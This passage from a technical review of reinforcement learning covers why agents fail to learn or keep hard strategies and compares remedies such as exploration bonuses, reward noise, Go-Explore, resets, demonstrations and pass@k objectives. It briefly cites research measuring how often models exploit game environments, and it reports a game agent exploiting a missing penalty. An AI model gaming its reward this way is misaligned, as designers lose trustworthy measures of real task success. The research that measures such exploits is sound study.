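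Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on questions the model had failed raised its score on the original test to 20.0%. Adding written critiques of its attempts raised the score to 25.75%. Giving hints during the attempts didn't prevent the collapse. But in the unfamiliar format, the model scored only 8.75% and 12.0% with the two successful methods, well below the untrained model's score. The original test score alone would have hidden this loss too.

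### What to log

Measuring success rates by difficulty is the most direct way to catch the loss in the 100-task example. The designer should assign tasks to difficulty groups before training and keep the groups fixed. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) goes further and lists the success rate for every goal in an expanded version of Crafter. After a billion steps, its agent almost always collected wood but found a sapphire or a ruby only about 1% of the time. The filter in *RAGEN-2* and the problem selection in SELF both use results for individual problems, which is some evidence that acting on those results helps. Using difficulty groups to choose checkpoints is reasonable, but these experiments didn't test it.

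It also makes sense to log how often the agent tries each important strategy and how often those attempts succeed. If a strategy produces successes in 2% of episodes, the agent may be trying it in 20% of episodes and usually failing, or trying it in 2% and always succeeding. In the first case the agent needs practice, and in the second it needs more incentive to use the strategy. Both problems occurred in the tool-use experiments, where one model kept calling tools but made more errors and another stopped calling them.

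*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses a similar split for exploits, reporting how often a model exploits a game and how often it wins when it doesn't. Such rates can mislead if the model uses a strategy only on problems where it is easy. Asking the model to use the strategy on a fixed set of problems avoids this. The best evidence that these rates are useful comes from TACA, which became less accurate without its comparison of attempts with and without tools. For most other strategies, logging them is sensible but untested advice. Rare strategies also take many attempts to measure. If an agent tries a strategy once in 1,000 attempts on average, about 3,000 attempts are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

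Logging each reward component separately adds almost no overhead and lets designers see whether a rising total comes from the task or from a bonus. The evidence that this logging improves training is weaker. Records of how episodes ended revealed the lava problem in Crafter, and changing the reward fixed it. But nobody has compared designers who see the separate components with designers who see only the total.

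## Remedies that change what the agent experiences

A designer can also keep the task's reward unchanged and change which situations the agent encounters during training, so that it succeeds at the hard strategy often enough to learn it. Exploration bonuses add to the reward, but they depend on how new a situation is rather than how well the agent does the task.

### Sizing an exploration bonus

Some bonuses, like the one in ExploRS, are based on visit counts. In a large world an agent rarely sees the same state twice, so other bonuses, such as random network distillation, reward the agent for reaching states where a network's predictions are wrong.

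*Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out two weaknesses of bonuses for reaching new states. New states aren't necessarily useful, and an agent can fixate on something unpredictable but meaningless, like a television showing static. Designers also usually have to balance the bonus against the task's reward by hand.

The corridor shows why that balance is difficult. Suppose the agent already knows the coin well and receives a bonus of β/√(1 + n) for entering a cell it has entered n times before. Ten forward steps then earn 10β/√(1 + n), ignoring the prize, and the coin earns 1. Walking forward is better only while

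n < 100β² − 1

With β = 0.1, the bonus never outweighs the coin. With β = 0.3, it outweighs the coin for 8 walks, and with β = 1, for 99. A single complete walk would reveal the prize, but an agent that is still learning needs many attempts before it completes one. To choose β, the designer would have to know the coin's value and the corridor's length. If β is far too large, the agent keeps visiting unfamiliar places after it has found the prize. Normalizing returns makes it easier to use one default β across many tasks, but it doesn't determine how large the bonus should be relative to an easy reward in the same task.

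### When a bonus helps and when it hurts

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) kept the bonus weight at 0.03 and varied the task's reward. They trained PPO agents with six kinds of neural network, ten runs each, with no bonus, an E3B bonus or a NovelD bonus. E3B gives a bonus at every step for observations unlike the others in the episode. NovelD gives one when the agent moves to a less familiar place, but only on its first visit there in each episode.

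In their main test, MysteryPath, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it until the episode ends. The researchers compared four rewards:

- *Sparse* pays 1 for reaching the goal.
- *Penalty* also charges 1/128 for each step off the path.
- *Distractor* instead adds 0.1/128 for re-entering a known tile. Even if the agent collected this forever, it would be worth only 0.16 after discounting.
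- *Progress* adds 0.1 for advancing along the path.

The table shows success rates for two of the networks, a newer design called GatedDeltaNet and an older one called GRU.

| Reward | GatedDeltaNet, no bonus | E3B | NovelD | GRU, no bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 17% | 63% | 59% | 14% | 18% | 18% |
| Penalty | 0% | 58% | 59% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| Distractor | 2% | 62% | 57% | 3% | 18% | 18% |
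| Progress | 67% | 65% | 82% | 31% | 18% | 26% |

With the penalty and no bonus, all six networks ended at zero. The agents moved at random until time ran out, but only on tiles they had learned were safe. A perfect agent would never incur this penalty, so the best policy is the same as with the sparse reward. But an agent that hasn't found the path yet can avoid the penalty only by not searching for the path. Tiered Reward prevents this problem by penalizing the agent for staying in an ordinary state.

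Either bonus got the agents moving again. E3B's bonus per step was 2.6 times the size of the penalty, and NovelD's was only 0.3 times, so Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus doesn't have to exceed the penalty. The NovelD figure may understate its effect if it is an average over all steps, because NovelD gives most of its reward on first visits.

A bonus is most useful when the task's reward doesn't teach the agent what it needs to know. How often the task gives reward doesn't predict whether a bonus helps. The distractor and progress rewards were designed to occur about equally often, but both bonuses greatly helped GatedDeltaNet with the distractor, while E3B lowered the success of four of the five networks with memory when the task already rewarded progress.

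The agent also has to be able to use what it finds. Adding the E3B bonus cut the success rate of a network without memory from 6% to almost zero, since an agent that forgets the path can't benefit from finding it. Across a tenfold range of bonus weights, a larger bonus helped the RetNet network but not the GRU network, so no single weight suited both.

Results in two other worlds confirm that the benefit depends on the task. In one, the agent had to look at an object near the start and remember it at a distant junction. Three of the networks did no better than chance without a bonus, but succeeded 91% to 98% of the time with E3B. In the other, the agent had to repeat a dictated sequence backward, which left nothing to explore, and neither bonus changed the success rate by more than 8 percentage points. All these tests used small worlds and one training algorithm.

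### Random noise in the rewards

Ma and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, random reward perturbation, which adds a random number to every reward and, unlike novelty bonuses, requires no extra network. The random numbers average zero, so they don't change any policy's expected return. In a single run, though, they push the value estimates and the policy in changing directions, which leads the agent to try more kinds of behavior. The noise shrinks to zero during training so that the agent can settle on a policy.

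They tested the noise on nine simulated control tasks, adding it to PPO and to SAC, a method that already has an entropy bonus. In a task where a robot hand manipulates a block and receives a reward only at the goal, SAC had a final return of 0.3 and PPO had 0. With noise, SAC reached 68 and PPO reached 60, close to the 70 or 71 reached by three methods that use novelty. The noisy agents usually took longer to learn than agents with a novelty bonus.

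In another test, a car had to climb out of a valley and lost reward for applying force. SAC learned to apply no force, but it reached the goal when trained with noisy rewards. Agents using random network distillation or ExploRS also reached the goal.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly when rewards are extremely sparse or the task is very long. Noise can move an agent away from a bad policy, but it doesn't make the agent keep moving in one direction, which an agent in Deep Sea would need to do at every step.

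### A separate policy for exploring

An agent trained on the sum of the task's reward and an exploration bonus learns a single policy for both doing the task and exploring. In *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive*, Zhang, Wetzel and colleagues (2019) instead trained one policy on the task's reward alone and another on the exploration bonus alone. Each episode has up to eight segments, and a scheduler picks one of the policies at random for each.

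They tested this in a two-corridor maze, which the agent saw in first person. One corridor had apples worth 0.05 each near the start, and the other had only a reward of 1 at the far end.

Suppose the agent can collect ten apples in one trip, worth 0.5 in total. If it has a single policy trained on the sum of the apple reward and the novelty bonus, exploring the empty corridor is better only if the corridor's bonus is at least 0.5 larger than the bonus among the apples. As the corridor becomes familiar, its bonus shrinks while the apples keep their value, so the agent may stop exploring the corridor before it reaches the end. A policy trained only on the bonus leaves the apples once they are more familiar than the corridor, regardless of how much they are worth.

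The exploration policy needs to stay in control long enough to reach the far reward. An episode lasts up to 1,350 steps, or about 169 per segment. If reaching the reward takes four segments, the random scheduler gives all of the first four to the exploration policy in one of every 16 episodes. More elaborate schedulers didn't consistently do better.

Both policies learn from the same store of experience, so the task policy can learn about the far reward as soon as the exploration policy finds it. This requires a method that can learn from another policy's actions, such as Q-learning. Standard PPO and GRPO learn mainly from their own recent attempts, so a designer can't simply add a separate exploration policy to them.

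Only the agent with two policies learned to reach the far reward in every run, though each method had only three runs. It was also much less sensitive to the relative scale of the bonus and the task's reward, as expected, since neither policy has to trade one off against the other.

Separate policies were less helpful in a harder maze with no small rewards, where V-shaped walls made the exits hard to find. With a standard curiosity bonus, a single policy succeeded in one of three runs and separate policies in none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the task policy, which had no reward to learn from, wasted half the time on random actions. Separate policies succeeded in all three runs with a new bonus that drew the agent toward doorways, where random actions could take it into the next room.

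### Returning before exploring

An agent with an exploration bonus can still lose a promising route. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes two ways this happens. In *detachment*, the agent uses up the bonus along a route, goes elsewhere, and has no incentive to come back and continue. In *derailment*, it tries to return but its random actions knock it off course. If an agent acts at random on 5% of steps and each random action ruins the route, it completes a 50-step return only about 8% of the time.

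Go-Explore keeps an archive of the different states it has reached and how it reached them. It picks a state from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. If it can restore a saved state of the game, it doesn't have to retrace its steps. In the corridor, an agent that had reached the ninth cell could restart there and would need only one more correct step.

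*First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore could substantially beat the human record of 1.2 million points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. In one version, a policy is trained to travel back to archived states instead of restoring them. Because losing a life carried no penalty, this agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. It often reached the end of the level with no lives left, and a bug in the game then kept it from continuing, so the researchers had to end each episode at the first death.

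Go-Explore needs a rule for which states count as different. It may discard an important state if the rule treats too many as the same, and its archive fills up with trivial variations if the rule distinguishes too many.

### Restarting at random

A simpler kind of reset sends the agent back to the start at random moments while keeping what it has learned. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) found that this can speed up learning in two ways. It cuts off long excursions in the wrong direction, which can help the agent find the goal more often. It also makes successful routes shorter on average, so Q-learning needs fewer successes to pass the goal's value back toward the start.

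The researchers separated these effects in a grid world where the agent always acted at random during training. At every reset rate, resetting sped up learning more than it sped up the random search for the goal. In a second world, with a cliff and gusts of wind, some reset rates slowed the search but still sped up learning. Resetting did not change the best route there, but lowering the discount factor made the agent prefer a longer route away from the cliff.

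They then trained DQN to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, with 2,048 runs at each reset rate. The results depended on both the valley and the reward:

| Valley | Reward of 1 at the goal | Penalty of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Moderate reset rates sped up learning | Little effect, and the highest rates did slight harm |
| Standard | No benefit | No benefit |

In the deep valley, a car without resets spends many steps far from the goal. If it receives a reward only at the goal, it learns nothing from those steps. A step penalty lets it learn from every step, and finding the goal is no longer the main obstacle. In the standard valley, the car finds the goal reliably anyway.

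Frequent resets stop the car from building up momentum. If a task requires 200 uninterrupted steps and the agent has a 0.1% chance of a reset at each one, it completes them 82% of the time. At 1% per step this falls to 13%, and at 5% to about 1 in 28,000. In the grid world, resetting at fixed intervals helped more than random resets at its best setting, but performance dropped more sharply if the interval was too short. Fixed-interval resets are the same as a time limit on each episode, which many designers already use.

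Random restarts help an agent that wastes time wandering, but not one that has to get a long sequence of actions exactly right. In Deep Sea they would only do harm, because the agent needs every step of the episode to reach the reward.

### Demonstrations and staged starts

Demonstrations let an agent start from a policy that already succeeds sometimes. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) applied this to *Minecraft*, where making a diamond pickaxe takes a human player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions on average. The researchers collected a small set of recordings with the players' keyboard and mouse actions, and used them to infer the likely actions in a much larger set of online videos. They trained a model to imitate those actions, then improved it with reinforcement learning.

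During reinforcement learning, the agent received a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent that had first learned from videos made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. OpenAI reports that an agent given the same kind of training from a random starting policy never learned to collect logs, which come at the beginning. Rewards for intermediate steps therefore weren't enough by themselves, because an agent acting at random couldn't complete even the early steps.

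*Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports later tests in which the trained agent made an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes, found diamonds in 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2%. The agent therefore found diamonds in about a quarter of the episodes in which it made an iron pickaxe, and made a diamond pickaxe in about a tenth of those in which it found diamonds. DreamerV3 collected diamonds without any human examples, so demonstrations aren't necessary to get that far.

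For language models, designers must decide whether a model needs demonstrations. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models on questions about patient records, bases this decision on the untrained model's pass@k on the training questions. If it is low, the model first learns from worked examples. Many of these questions have only a few possible answers, so guessing raises pass@k. The researchers therefore also use a stricter version that requires consistently correct answers.

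A staged start makes the first success easier and then removes the help. In the corridor, a designer could start the agent one step from the prize, then two steps away, and so on, each time allowing just enough steps to reach it. If the agent remembers the later steps, it has only one new step to learn at each stage, which takes about two attempts. It would need around 20 attempts for the whole corridor instead of about a thousand.

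POPE does something similar with the opening of a known solution. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) instead takes mathematics problems that a model failed in all 64 attempts and rewrites them in easier formats. The model solves more of the rewritten problems, and after training on its own correct answers, it also does better on the originals. However, formats with few possible answers make lucky guesses more common.

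*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses a temporary reward to get a similar effect on programming problems that a model never solves. Training failed when the reward required passing every test. The researchers first rewarded the model for the share of tests it passed, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. After the switch, the model passed every test in less than 1% of attempts for about 450 steps before it started to learn the problems, so stopping after 400 steps would have made the method look like a failure.

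All of these methods need something the original task doesn't provide, such as recordings, solutions, easier versions or partial credit, so they are of little use when nobody knows what the hard strategy looks like.

### Combining several rewards

Sometimes the designer knows which skills might help but not when the agent should use them. In *NetHack*, an agent usually makes progress by going down, but it sometimes has to go back up to reach another branch of the dungeon. The agent ignores a fixed bonus for going up if the bonus is too small, and stops making progress downward if it is too large.

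Matthews and colleagues let the agent adjust such bonuses as it plays. Their method, Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces, uses five rewards, one each for seeing new map tiles, going up, wearing better armor, eating and gaining experience. A high-level policy chooses a weight for each reward and how long to keep those weights, from 1 to 128 steps. A low-level policy then acts to maximize the weighted sum. The high-level policy learns only from the main reward, the one for new map tiles, so it has no incentive to use the other rewards unless they help the agent see new tiles.

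This agent learned more slowly than the others at first, but it overtook them after about 5 billion steps and had the highest score after 40 billion. It found the entrance to Sokoban, a branch reachable only by going up, about twice as often as the next best method. Adding more rewards generally improved its results, whereas an earlier method that followed one reward at a time got worse.

Matthews and colleagues attribute the benefit of the high-level policy to better exploration rather than planning further ahead. Changing the policy's discount factor had little effect, and even with a value near 0.99 it beat an ordinary PPO agent that used 0.9995. They also describe the method as automatic tuning of bonuses. With three possible sizes for each of the four extra rewards, testing every fixed combination would have taken 81 experiments of five runs each, and the bonuses could not have changed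 during an episode.

The designer still has to supply useful rewards, and the method has so far needed billions of steps. *NetHack* can be simulated quickly enough for that, but a robot or a large language model usually can't collect that much experience.

### Rewarding the best of several tries

Judging a policy by its best result over several attempts can also change what the agent tries. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) call this objective *ReMax* in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*. It rewards variety because repeating an action that gives the same outcome can't improve on the first attempt.

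Suppose one of two actions pays 1 and the other pays nothing. The agent doesn't know which is which, but thinks there is a 75% chance that action A pays. With one attempt, it should always choose A. With two attempts and credit for the better one, it does best by choosing A 75% of the time. This raises its expected score from 0.75 to about 0.81.

The same objective can make an uncertain hard strategy worth trying. If an easy action always pays 2 and a hard one has a 10% chance of paying 10, the hard action averages 1, and an agent trained the ordinary way should never choose it. Under this objective, an agent with two attempts should choose it 31% of the time. This works only if the agent's estimates allow for a reward of 10. An agent that has never succeeded may confidently estimate that the hard action is worth nothing.

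When the rewards are known and only the correct action earns one, ReMax has the same formula as the pass@k objective, with the number of attempts written as m instead of k, but m doesn't have to be a whole number. The table shows the factor by which ReMax multiplies the ordinary update.

| Current probability of the correct action | m = 1.2 | m = 2 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 7.9 |
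| 50% | 1.04 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.2 | 0.0000008 |

At 0.1%, using two attempts doubles the update, but the ordinary update there is 250 times smaller than at 50%. The objective therefore does much more to slow an agent that is about to commit to an action than to help it find a rare one.

An agent usually can't try several actions from exactly the same situation, so Nishimori and colleagues use a critic to estimate each action's return. On four simplified Atari games, their method worked best with m between 1.2 and 1.4 and beat PPO with an entropy bonus. On Craftax, an extended version of Crafter, it earned 11.9% of the maximum reward, the same as PPO with an entropy bonus and a similar critic. PPO earned 9.3% without the bonus.

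More exploration isn't always better. On ten full Atari games that researchers had classified as hard to explore, agents did best with m at 0.9 or 1, and PPO did better without an entropy bonus than with one. All ten games give frequent rewards, and Nishimori and colleagues suggest that they need less exploration than expected from that classification. They also found that their agents explored mostly by acting more randomly, which wouldn't be enough in Deep Sea.

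Results with language models fit this account. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that rewarding the best of k answers kept a model's answers more varied than ordinary training did and also improved its pass@1. But Qu and colleagues found that larger values of k made results worse on problems where success started near zero, because the objective gives no reward when every attempt fails.

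### Matching the remedy to the failure

The right remedy depends on whether the agent never found the hard strategy, found it but kept choosing an easier one, or learned it and then lost it. Researchers can usually tell these apart by recording how often the agent tries the strategy and how often it succeeds. Most of the remedies above address the first failure. For the third, the most direct evidence comes from TACA, which keeps training the model on stored successes, and from the tool-use experiments that alternated reinforcement learning with supervised training.

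| Remedy | Failure it mainly addresses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration bonus | Never found | Wrong size, or a task reward that already guides the agent |
| Random reward noise | Never found, because the agent settled too early | Very long tasks or very rare rewards |
| Separate exploration policy | Never found, because an easy reward distracts the agent | Methods that can't learn from another policy's actions |
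| Returning to archived states | Never found, because the agent loses promising routes | No way to return, or a poor choice of what to archive |
| Random restarts | Never found, because the agent wanders | Tasks that need long uninterrupted sequences |
| Demonstrations and staged starts | Never found | No examples, solutions or easier versions available |
| Adjustable mix of rewards | Found but outcompeted, because the skill helps only at times | No useful extra rewards, or too little experience |
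| Best of several tries | Found but outcompeted | Success rates near zero |
| Training on stored successes | Learned and then lost | No successes to store |
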